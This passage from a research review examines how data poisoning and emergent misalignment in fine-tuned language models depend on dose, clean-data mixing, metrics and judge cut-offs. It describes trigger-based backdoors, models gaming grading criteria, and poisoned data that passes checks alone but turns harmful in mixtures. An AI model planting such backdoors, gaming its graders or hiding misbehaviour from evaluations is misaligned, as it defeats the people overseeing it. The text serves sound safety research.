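Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β needed for 80% success by about 17%. The formula describes a smooth S-shaped curve that shifts slightly to the right as n grows. Its smoothness is not evidence against a jump, because the search for a formula could combine only addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different equation.

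### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found a case where adding clean data made the difference between no backdoor and a strong one, so the count of poisoned examples can't be all that matters. The poison was the number lists described earlier, which a German-speaking teacher had written in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The clean data was similar lists that the original model had written for other users.

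A Qwen3-8B student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. With clean lists added to the same 5,000, the rate of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael climbed, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 clean lists. The student never answered other prompts in German. If the dose is the number of poisoned lists, all these students received the same dose, but their responses range from 0% to 72%. If the dose is the poisoned fraction of the data, the response climbs from 0% to 72% as the dose falls from 100% to 4.8%.

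The students with more clean data also trained for longer, but the extra steps do not explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained one group on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the students given the largest mixture, and it gave no German answers. Another group trained on only poisoned lists, 100,000 of them, and reached at most 4.0% German answers. These controls cover the two ends of the curve, not the mixtures in between.

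Every student trained for the same number of steps because the total was fixed at 30,000 lists. In this experiment, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and returned to 0% with 100% poison. In a second set of runs, with newly generated data and a small change to the training settings, the rate was only 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the height or position of the peak.

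The same pattern appeared for misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked it to do so. The clean examples were normal answers under a normal system prompt. Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the gaming prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%.

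The content of the clean data matters as well as the amount. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the trait. This may help reconcile the results with those of Souly and colleagues, whose Llama training sets always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Those sets already contained the contrast, and the data that Souly and colleagues varied was ordinary instruction data.

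Poisoning can work without any clean data, but it takes far more poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google. With 3,000 poisoned lists in a fixed set of 30,000, the model answered in German at an average peak rate of 42.7%. With poisoned lists alone, the average peak was 26% for 50,000 lists and 52% for 75,000. Matching the 42.7% rate without clean data therefore took roughly 17 to 25 times as many poisoned lists.

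### A regression account of dilution

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model that treats the trait as the sum of two contributions, one from the task (continuing a number list) and one from the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so poisoned data alone can't show whether German is associated with the task or the trigger.

The model resolves the tie with *ridge regression*, which fits data while penalizing large coefficients. The task makes up most of the prompt and the trigger is a single name, so a smaller coefficient on the task can account for the same trait. The penalty therefore favors linking German to number lists. An ordinary chat question contains no number list, so the trait stays hidden.

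Clean examples contain the task without the trait. They push the task's contribution toward zero, leaving the trigger to account for German. In a chat prompt that contains the trigger, the student then shows an expected fraction L of the teacher's trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The constants a and c give the strength of the penalty on the task and the trigger, respectively. Both are in units of examples, and a is much smaller than c. q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

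Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Unrelated data (q = 0) has no effect. For a fixed total number of examples, L is greatest when the poisoned fraction is about √q/(1 + √q), which is at most one half.

The formula is smooth, so any threshold in it is only a point where L crosses a chosen criterion. With the same constants and q = 1, we can calculate where L crosses one half as bad data replaces clean data.

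| Total examples | L reaches one half at | Bad examples at that point | L drops below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | never | – | never reaches it |
| 10,000 | 18.4% bad | 1,835 | 82.2% bad |
| 30,000 | 5.3% bad | 1,584 | 94.9% bad |
| 100,000 | 1.5% bad | 1,523 | 98.5% bad |

Someone who studied only the largest set would report a threshold at 1.5%, and someone who studied only the smallest would report none. The number of bad examples at which L crosses one half is much more stable than the fraction, but only because there is plenty of clean data. With fewer than 1,450 clean examples, L stays below one half no matter how many bad examples there are.

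No formula with a single threshold can describe a curve that rises and then falls. A researcher who tested only 0% and 100% poison would find no effect and fit a flat line. One who stopped at 30% would see a rise and might expect worse at higher doses. Nor can the threshold be bracketed between the highest dose without an effect and the lowest dose with one, because the highest dose without an effect is 100%, above every dose that has one. A developer who checked a suspicious dataset for safety by fine-tuning a model on it alone could approve data that becomes harmful when mixed with other data.

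A boundary on a plot of bad count against clean count describes such a result better than any single dose. In the regression model, the boundary for L = 0.5 is the set of points where c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) = 1. An ordinary dose–response study measures points along one line in this plot, and the study's design determines which line.

Measurements inside the network give the account some support. Adding the German instruction to the original model shifted its internal state by 736 units. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, prompts with the name Michael shifted the state by 100 units in the German direction, and prompts with other names shifted it by 51, but the student still answered in English. In a student trained on the mixture, prompts with Michael shifted the state by 600 units.

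The formula also conflicts with some results. It predicts that L stays near zero for poisoned data alone at any count, but Gemma reached 100% with 200,000 lists. It also implies that more data of both kinds should always strengthen the effect, but in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 150,000 examples of each kind produced less misalignment (26%) than 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples (70%). Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis.

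### Examples, repetitions and updates

Even a count of bad examples is ambiguous, because a model can see the same example many times. Clarke and colleagues showed Qwen students 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists ten times each, and two separate sets of runs averaged 72.0% and 76.7% German answers. Students that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists once each averaged 84.0%. The results are similar despite a tenfold difference in the number of distinct lists, which suggests that total exposures are the better measure of dose.

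Gemma's results on poisoned data alone suggest the opposite. Students trained on 15,000 lists fifty times each never answered in German, while those trained on 75,000 lists ten times each peaked at an average of 52% German answers. Both groups had 750,000 exposures and the same number of training steps, so the difference came from the number of distinct lists.

The distribution of poisoned examples across batches also matters. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, though slightly fewer training steps.

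Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples. When 10% of each batch is poisoned, the model sees 1,024 poisoned examples in ten steps, and at 50% it sees them in two. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Denser poisoning therefore raises the threshold when dose is counted in poisoned examples and lowers it slightly when dose is counted in steps. They expect this to matter little in realistic attacks, where few poisoned examples would share a batch.

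The amount of poison per batch can also matter. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Clarke and colleagues' Qwen students gave no German answers after training on 400 poisoned lists. With 500, their peak rates averaged 21.3%. The apparent threshold between 400 and 500 depends on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, all nine students trained with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, although they took more steps. With batches of 256, three students peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%.

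The result at 500 isn't stable even at a batch size of 128. Three more students peaked at 30%, 0% and 0%, and another two at 0% and 6%. Clarke and colleagues observe that the minimum corresponds to about one poisoned example per batch, but this is not a general rule. With 1,500 poisoned lists, students peaked at 42% or more even when batches averaged 0.48 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned its backdoor with batches of a single example.

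The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also moves the threshold. When Souly and colleagues cut it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Data order can matter too. With Llama, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. A critical count therefore applies to one training recipe, which studies should report along with the count.

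### Why the threshold differs between health and code

These ambiguities affect the mixture experiments of Wang and colleagues, who replaced correct answers with incorrect ones in sets of 6,000. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they included a model fine-tuned entirely on correct answers.

| Incorrect share | Incorrect examples | Correct examples | Misalignment, health advice | Misalignment, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
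| 0% | 0 | 6,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 600 | 5,400 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 5.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 18.2% | 0% |
| 75% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 600 | 49.0% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 6,000 | 0 | 61.5% | 17.7% |

The thresholds of 25% for health and 75% for code are the points where each curve reaches a chosen level, which Wang and colleagues describe as mild misalignment. The health curve rises across most of the range, while the code curve stays near zero until 90% and rises mostly after that. Another code mixture between 90% and 100% gave 10.9% misalignment, so at least part of that final rise is gradual.

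Code causes less misalignment overall than health, and its misalignment also rises later as the fraction of incorrect data increases. At 75% incorrect data, the health score is half of its final value, while the code score is only 4% of its final value.

The late rise for code could reflect the disappearance of correct examples more than the growth of incorrect ones. Between 90% and 100%, the number of incorrect examples grows by only a ninth and the last 600 correct examples disappear, but the misalignment score grows almost twelvefold. On an axis showing incorrect examples per correct one, the doses would be 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and infinity at 100%, so the steep rise after 90% would be spread over an unbounded range.

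Other experiments show that clean data can suppress this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment had almost vanished. However, the correct examples came after the insecure ones in that experiment, whereas the mixtures included both throughout training.

Clarke and colleagues mixed risky financial advice with ordinary instruction examples. Training a student model on 1,500 risky examples alone made 19% to 25% of its answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the untrained model's 4.8%. But when the risky examples came with a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, the ordinary examples removed the misalignment only on test prompts without that instruction. When the test prompts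 included it, 49% to 54% of the answers were still misaligned. Whether clean data dilutes the dose therefore depends on whether the bad examples carry a marker that the clean ones lack, and on whether the test prompts include that marker.

Wang and colleagues' incorrect code had no such mark, so dilution is a plausible explanation for the high threshold. Training on 4,500 insecure examples without any correct ones would test this explanation. If that model scored well above 0.7%, the apparent threshold at 75% would depend largely on the 1,500 correct examples in the mixture. A larger training set would show whether the threshold depends on the fraction or the number of incorrect examples. In a set of 60,000 health examples, 1,500 incorrect answers would be a dose of 2.5%, and the original experiment doesn't show whether they would still cause misalignment.

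## How the metric can create or hide a jump

Wang and colleagues' models scored 0% for misalignment when half of the training code was incorrect, but the models may still have changed. A misalignment rate counts only answers bad enough to pass a cutoff, so a model's answers can get much worse before the rate rises. Once the answers are close to the cutoff, a small further change can raise the rate sharply.

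The *metric* is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. The same trained models can show a gradual change under one metric and a sudden jump under another.

### A cut-off on a continuous score

Suppose a judge gives each answer a harm score from 0 to 100, and the researcher counts an answer as misaligned if it scores above a cut-off τ. At dose d, let the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(d) and standard deviation σ. The misalignment rate is then

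R(d) = Φ((μ(d) − τ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the mean score rises linearly, μ(d) = 10 + 0.8d, where d is the percentage of bad data, and the cut-off is 70.

| Bad data | Mean harm score | Rate if σ = 20 | Rate if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 30 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| 60% | 58 | 27.4% | 0.8% |
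| 70% | 66 | 42.1% | 21.2% |
| 80% | 74 | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 82 | 72.6% | 99.2% |
| 100% | 90 | 84.1% | 100% |

The last column looks like a phase transition between 60% and 90%, even though the mean score has no threshold. Φ reaches 10% at z = −1.28 and 90% at z = 1.28, so the mean has to change by 2.56σ to move the rate between 10% and 90%. The transition width is therefore 2.56σ divided by the slope of the mean, which gives 64 points of dose for σ = 20, 16 for σ = 5, and about 3 for σ = 1.

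A cut-off can also hide a jump. If the mean score jumps from 10 to 40 at some dose and σ is 5, the rate of scores above a cut-off of 70 stays at practically zero on both sides of that dose, because 40 is still six standard deviations below the cut-off.

Researchers who have kept their judge's scores can test for this artifact by recomputing the rate at different cut-offs, without training anything. In the example, the rate passes 50% where the mean equals the cut-off τ, at d = (τ − 10)/0.8. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 therefore moves the crossing from a dose of 50% to 100%. A real jump in the mean would stay at the same dose under every cut-off, although the height of the resulting jump in the rate would vary.

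This assumes that the scores all shift together as the dose rises. Suppose instead that every answer is either harmless, with a score near 10, or harmful, with a score near 90, and that more bad data only raises the share of harmful ones. Any cut-off between the two groups then gives the same rate, and the mean score rises linearly with that rate. A sharp rise in the rate would be a real rise in harmful answers rather than an artifact of the cut-off. Readers can tell which case applies from a histogram of the scores at each dose, but not from a plot of rates alone.

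### When every part has to be right

Some metrics count an answer only if all of it is correct. An attacker might plant a backdoor that makes a model write one exact command, for example. If the command has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the rate of exact matches is

R = p^L.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
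|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 43.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 53.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| 0.98 | 81.7% | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% |

A nine-point improvement in per-token accuracy raises the chance of matching all 50 tokens from almost zero to well over half. If per-token accuracy rose steadily with the dose, the attack would seem to start working suddenly, and only at a high dose. A longer command would push that dose higher, so the apparent threshold depends partly on the command's length.

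Taking logarithms gives ln R = L · ln p, so dividing the log of the match rate by L recovers the log of the accuracy per token. This assumes that each token's correctness is independent of the others. If a model has memorized a command, it will usually get the rest right once it gets the first few tokens right. Its success rate therefore stays close to the rate at which it starts correctly, and the curve is gentler than p^L.

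The opposite rule counts an answer as bad if any part of it is bad. With k parts, each bad with probability q, the rate is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For 50 sentences and q = 5%, the rate is already 92%. This metric nearly reaches its maximum at low doses, so it would hide a jump in q from 10% to 50%.

### Floors and ceilings

Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a finite sample will often measure a very small rate as zero. Suppose the true misalignment rate grows tenfold with each step up in dose, from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In a test of 800 answers at each dose, the expected numbers of misaligned answers are 0.008, 0.08, 0.8, 8 and 80. The test will very likely find none at the first two doses, and it has a 45% chance of finding none at the third. On a plot of the measured rates, the model looks safe up to the third dose and then becomes misaligned. On a logit scale, which shows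 log-odds, the true rates lie on a nearly straight line, at −11.5, −9.2, −6.9, −4.6 and −2.2.

A sample of 800 answers is realistic, since many studies of emergent misalignment take 100 answers to each of eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues' original work. When none of the 800 answers is bad, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad answers still extends to 0.46%, and it applies only to those eight questions. For rare events, the checklist for misalignment research in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) includes stating the base rate, discussing significance when only a few answers are bad, and considering methods for estimating very small probabilities.

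Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Of its 918 coherent answers to the standard questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless answers about subjects such as manure and stool samples gave 4.5%. Another group had reported a similar rate, 4.0%, for training on misaligned code. A curve that starts from a model without any fine-tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues' did, can therefore jump at the first dose even if the bad examples have no effect.

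Ceilings compress the other end of the curve. Domingues and colleagues measured this in EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment, which tracks eight kinds of bad behavior before and after fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the deception prompts before any fine-tuning, so its rate could rise by only 30 points. It rose by 12 on average. The benchmark therefore divides each rise by the room available,

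Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which turns those 12 points into a shift of about 0.43. Dividing by a constant makes behaviors with different baselines comparable, but it can't straighten a curve that flattens near 100%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued over such artifacts in *emergent abilities*, which are abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved quickly. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that this sudden improvement came from nonlinear or discontinuous metrics rather than a fundamental change in the larger models, according to the summary in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Exact match is a nonlinear metric, and accuracy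 on multiple-choice questions is discontinuous because each question scores either 0 or 1.

Du and colleagues tested the explanation by training more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted performance on 12 datasets against *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

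Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. RACE, a reading test, is scored by multiple-choice accuracy just as MMLU is, but performance on it improved from the start. This also shows that the scoring rule can't be the whole reason for the flat stretch on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ because of how difficult their questions are.

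The second continuous metric, the *Brier score*, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better, and it was already falling before the loss reached 2.2. Du and colleagues caution that a falling Brier score does not always mean better performance. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an expected score of 1.5. If it spreads its confidence evenly instead, its score is 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the answer. So while a discontinuous metric can hide progress, a continuous one can also mislead by showing progress where there is none.

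Du and colleagues call a loss of 2.2 a tipping point, but they describe something closer to a kink than a jump, because performance "gradually climbs" below that loss. Their result shows that a flat stretch followed by a rise can remain when the metric changes. It doesn't show that performance jumps at one value of the loss, and a smooth curve with a very gentle start could look the same.

By 2026, surveys of the field covered both explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, has a section on metrics and apparent jumps, followed by one on mathematical models in which emergence can be worked out exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to detect phase transitions, what changes inside a model beforehand, and why they happen. Neither explanation covers every case, so a researcher who finds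 a sudden change still has to check the metric.

### Judge cut-offs in studies of misalignment

In the usual misalignment rate, a response counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence filter is there because gibberish and refusals can also score low on alignment.

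Filtering out incoherent answers can change the shape of a dose–response curve. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers score low on alignment at some dose, and 200 of those are gibberish. If all the other answers are coherent, the reported misalignment rate is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. If more bad data makes more of the harmful answers incoherent, this rate can level off or fall while the model gets worse. Plotting the share of coherent answers at each dose would reveal this.

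The alignment cut-off can also create a jump because judge models often give round-number scores. Gupta and colleagues rescored stored answers from a model that another group had trained on legal data. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 26.9% of the answers were misaligned if the rule was "below 30" and 42.0% if it was "30 or below", because about 15% had scored exactly 30. This clumping has much the same effect as a small σ in the normal model. If a little more bad data lowers the scores of a clump of answers from 30 to 20, the misalignment rate under the "below 30" rule jumps by the size of the clump.

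Published studies differ on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores misalignment instead of alignment, and it counts scores of 70 or more. That is equivalent to an alignment score of 30 or less, while the usual rule counts only scores below 30.

A weighted score removes most of the clumping. The judge assigns a probability to each number it might give, and the researcher averages the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. With weighted scores, Gupta and colleagues got 32.7% for the legal model under both rules. But the method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which newer commercial models often don't provide. Domingues and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 mini and an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, because the base GPT-5 models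 did not return these probabilities and GPT-6 Astra rejected requests for them.

The misalignment rate also depends on the judge. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0% on identical answers. If a laboratory scored its low doses with one judge and its high doses with the other, the curve would show a jump of about four points even if the models behaved the same at every dose.

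In other checks, the choice of cut-offs seemed to matter little. Domingues and colleagues recomputed their benchmark with 15 combinations of cut-offs, from 10 to 50 for misalignment and from 30 to 70 for coherence. The ranking of their eight models never changed by more than one swap between neighbors. The size of the average shift varied by 3% to 12% (the standard deviation divided by the mean), apart from one model whose shift was practically zero. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs from 20 to 40 to 509,453 scored answers. At every cut-off, more than 96% of 75 training runs showed an effect in the same direction. Bakman and colleagues varied their misalignment cut-off from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the overall pattern of misalignment before and after fine-tuning stayed the same.

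None of these checks supports a threshold claim, because none tests the shape of a dose–response curve. In the normal model, a higher mean harm score raises the rate under every cut-off, so a before-and-after comparison will show a change in the same direction whichever cut-off the researcher chooses. But the dose at which the rate starts to rise sharply can still depend on the cut-off. EMERGE also uses weighted scores and averages them over many behaviors and datasets, which smooths out the clumps that Gupta and colleagues found in single models.

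Agreement between judges is also only limited evidence that their scores are accurate. The two EMERGE judges agreed well with each other, at a *kappa* of 0.80. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) But their average agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.6, and for deception it was 0.44 and 0.36. If both judges miss mild deception, their scores will produce a flat curve at low doses even if deception is rising.

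### Safe doses that depend on the questions

The choice of test questions can matter more than the cut-off. Averaged over the eight EMERGE models, training on insecure code and training on a set of bad math answers each gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions. But the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 of the maximum possible change, and the math data shifted deception by 0.31. A dose that leaves the standard rate at zero may already have changed the model's behavior in other ways.

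This problem is more troubling when researchers dilute the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other dishes were safe. No model gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions at any of these doses, so one could easily conclude that 30% is a safe dose.

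The researchers then reworded the same questions to mention the sea. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became a question about doing so in the maritime industry. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to that version 4.3% of the time. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 1.4% for a question about guests at a seafood dinner party. These individual rates are rough, since at 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. But misalignment on the sea-related questions increased with the share of poisonous recipes, so their curve was already rising where the curve for the standard questions was flat.

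The gap was much wider for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful chat, trained three models per mixture, and tested each model twice, the second time with a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, standard test | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard test | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
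|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on insecure code alone does misbehave in the standard test, so anyone who used only that test would place the threshold above 90%. With the coding prompt, most of GPT-4o's rise in misalignment came before 20%. It gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, and raising the dose from 20% to 90% added less than three points.

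The mixture probably teaches the model when to misbehave. Clarke and colleagues' experiments with risky financial advice also suggest this, because ordinary examples removed the misalignment only on prompts that lacked the malicious instruction used in training. A flat stretch on general questions could mean either that the bad data had no effect or that its effect is limited to prompts that resemble it. The flat part of Wang and colleagues' code curve has the same two possible explanations, though they diluted their incorrect code with correct code rather than chat.

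General questions can also give misleading results when the training data is not a mixture. Bakman and colleagues trained models on farming and breeding examples in which selecting animals by sex is appropriate. Of the models' answers to questions about the equal treatment of men and women, 29% to 51% were misaligned, compared with at most 1.8% of their answers to the eight standard questions.

Averaging over questions can also hide jumps. In the coding-prompt results of Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment rose smoothly on average, but on some questions it appeared abruptly beyond a certain share of insecure code, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. They trained six models at three of the mixtures to check that the peaks and troughs were not noise. If eight questions each switched from 0% to 100% at a different dose, their average would climb in eight steps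 of 12.5 points, which would look like a steady slope if researchers tested only a few widely spaced doses. Picking out one of the abrupt questions afterward can create a false jump, since one of eight noisy curves may well look like a step by chance.

### Log-odds and likelihoods beside the rate

The simplest remedy is to plot the log-odds of the rate next to the rate itself. The log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a cut-off compresses it, but a true jump still appears as a jump on both scales. In the normal model, applying the inverse of Φ to the rate gives exactly (μ(d) − τ)/σ, which is a straight line if the mean changes steadily with dose. The log-odds approximate this except at very small and very large rates.

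Log-odds can't reveal a rate of bad answers too low for the sample to detect. If none of 800 answers is bad, the log-odds are minus infinity. A common fix adds 0.5 to the counts of both bad and good answers, giving ln(0.5/800.5), or −7.4. Every dose with no bad answers is then plotted at −7.4, a new floor that depends only on the number of answers. To measure rates below it, the researcher needs either more answers or a measure that doesn't rely on sampling.

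Likelihoods are such a measure. Instead of waiting for the model to write something harmful, the researcher takes a fixed pair of answers to a prompt, one aligned and one misaligned, and computes how probable the model finds each. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, define the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

q(y | x) = (1/|y|) · Σ ln P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y),

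where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and the sum runs over all of them. The margin is

S = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer).

A margin of zero means the model assigns the two answers equal probability per token. The margin changes even when the misaligned answer is too rare to appear in a sample, so it can show whether the model is still changing where the measured rate is flat.

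Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. On ten validation prompts, the average margin rose by about 0.29 in each model, and the margin rose on nine of the ten pairs. Because the margin is an average per token, this rise is large over a whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, it multiplies the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by e²⁹, or about 4 trillion.

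Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge, though, that the margin does not predict the rate. On nine other prompts, the three models had average margins close to zero (−0.009, 0.013 and −0.022), but they gave misaligned answers 39%, 51% and 42% of the time when they wrote freely. A model can be harmful in many ways that the fixed answer does not represent. The medical model had also written both answers in every pair, so the other two models were scored on another model's wording. Haseeb and Tahir compared models, not doses, but a researcher could measure the margin at every dose.

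The EMERGE software offers three tests that compare the probabilities of answers, although Domingues and colleagues used only freely written answers in their paper. One test compares two lettered options, another compares whole answers, and the third compares the first token at which two answers diverge. All three record a misaligned preference when the misaligned option is more probable. This puts a cut-off where the margin between the two probabilities is zero, so counting misaligned preferences can make a steady drift look like a step. It is better to plot the margin itself, which shows changes on either side of the cut-off.

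What a smooth margin means for users depends on how the model chooses its words. Take a choice between two single tokens, one harmful and one harmless, and let s be the difference between their log-probabilities. Models usually sample with a *temperature* T, which controls how strongly they favor the likelier token. The chance of the harmful one is

P(harmful) = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)).

If s rises by 0.05 for each point of dose, the transition is 88 points wide at a temperature of 1 and 9 points wide at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so its behavior flips completely at the dose where s passes zero, even though the log-probabilities are just as smooth as in the other two cases.

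That flip is a real jump for people using the model at temperature zero, because they see only the answers, not the log-probabilities. Exact match can also be the right metric for an attack, since a 50-token command with one wrong token may do nothing. A gradual change in the underlying probabilities makes the danger easier to forecast, but it doesn't reduce the harm the answers do.

A threshold claim should therefore make clear whether it concerns what users will experience or how training itself works. Supporting a claim about users' experience requires measuring the rate at the temperature they will use and on prompts that include the cues from the training data. If the claim is that training itself has a qualitatively different effect beyond some dose, the break should also appear in the margin or the raw judge scores, and it should stay at the same dose when the cut-off moves. Two separate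 clusters of runs on a continuous measure would be stronger evidence, because a cut-off could not have created them.

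## Variation between training runs and what averages conceal

Two runs at the same dose can produce very different models, yet most dose–response plots show either one run per dose or the average of a few. Neither kind of plot reliably shows how individual models change. If every run switches abruptly but at a different dose, the average can still rise smoothly. When only one run is plotted per dose, variation between runs can look like a jump even though the average rises smoothly.

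### How abrupt runs average to a smooth curve

Suppose every run ends either clean, with a response of 0, or fully corrupted, with a response of 1. Let T be the dose at which a given run would switch, which differs from seed to seed. The expected response at dose d is the share of runs that have switched by then:

R(d) = P(T ≤ d).

If the switching doses follow a logistic distribution with center m and scale 1/b, this share is by definition

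R(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(d − m))).

That is the formula for the steep sigmoid, with a baseline of 0 and a total rise of 1. A perfect logistic fit to the average is therefore no evidence that any single model changes gradually. In this case the slope of the average only measures how much the runs differ. The standard deviation of the switching doses is 1.81/b and the transition width is 4.39/b, so the width is about 2.4 standard deviations. If runs switch at 20% bad data on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average rises from 10% to 90% over about 12 points of dose.

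The average across runs jumps only where many runs switch at the same dose. At dose t, the jump equals P(T = t), the share of runs that switch at exactly that dose.

Researchers can't observe T directly, because they train each model at one dose, and adding examples also changes the order of the data. But the formula uses only the share of corrupted runs at each dose, which they can estimate.

An average misalignment rate of 10% across training runs could mean that every model gives bad answers a tenth of the time, or that nine models in ten are safe and the tenth always gives bad answers. The difference matters to a developer because retraining with a new seed won't help in the first case but probably will in the second, where a short test is enough to recognize the bad model.

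### How single runs can look like a jump

When each run is scored as either corrupted (1) or not (0) and each dose gets only one run, every plotted point is 0 or 1. Suppose the share of corrupted runs rises steadily over six doses, from 0% to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A sweep with one run per dose will still show a single switch from 0 to 1 about 61% of the time. The dose at which the switch appears depends partly on luck, so a second sweep could easily put the "threshold" at a different dose.

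Runs that change gradually can be misleading too. Between 18 and 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's runs at the same dose had a typical standard deviation of 16 points, while the fitted average rose by at most 10 points per extra example. If the deviations are roughly normal, a single run will score at least 40 points higher than a single run with one fewer poisoned example about 9% of the time. A sweep contains several such pairs, and a reader is likely to notice the largest gap.

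The same problem affects thresholds measured in training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than one trained on secure code. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

### Holding the dose fixed

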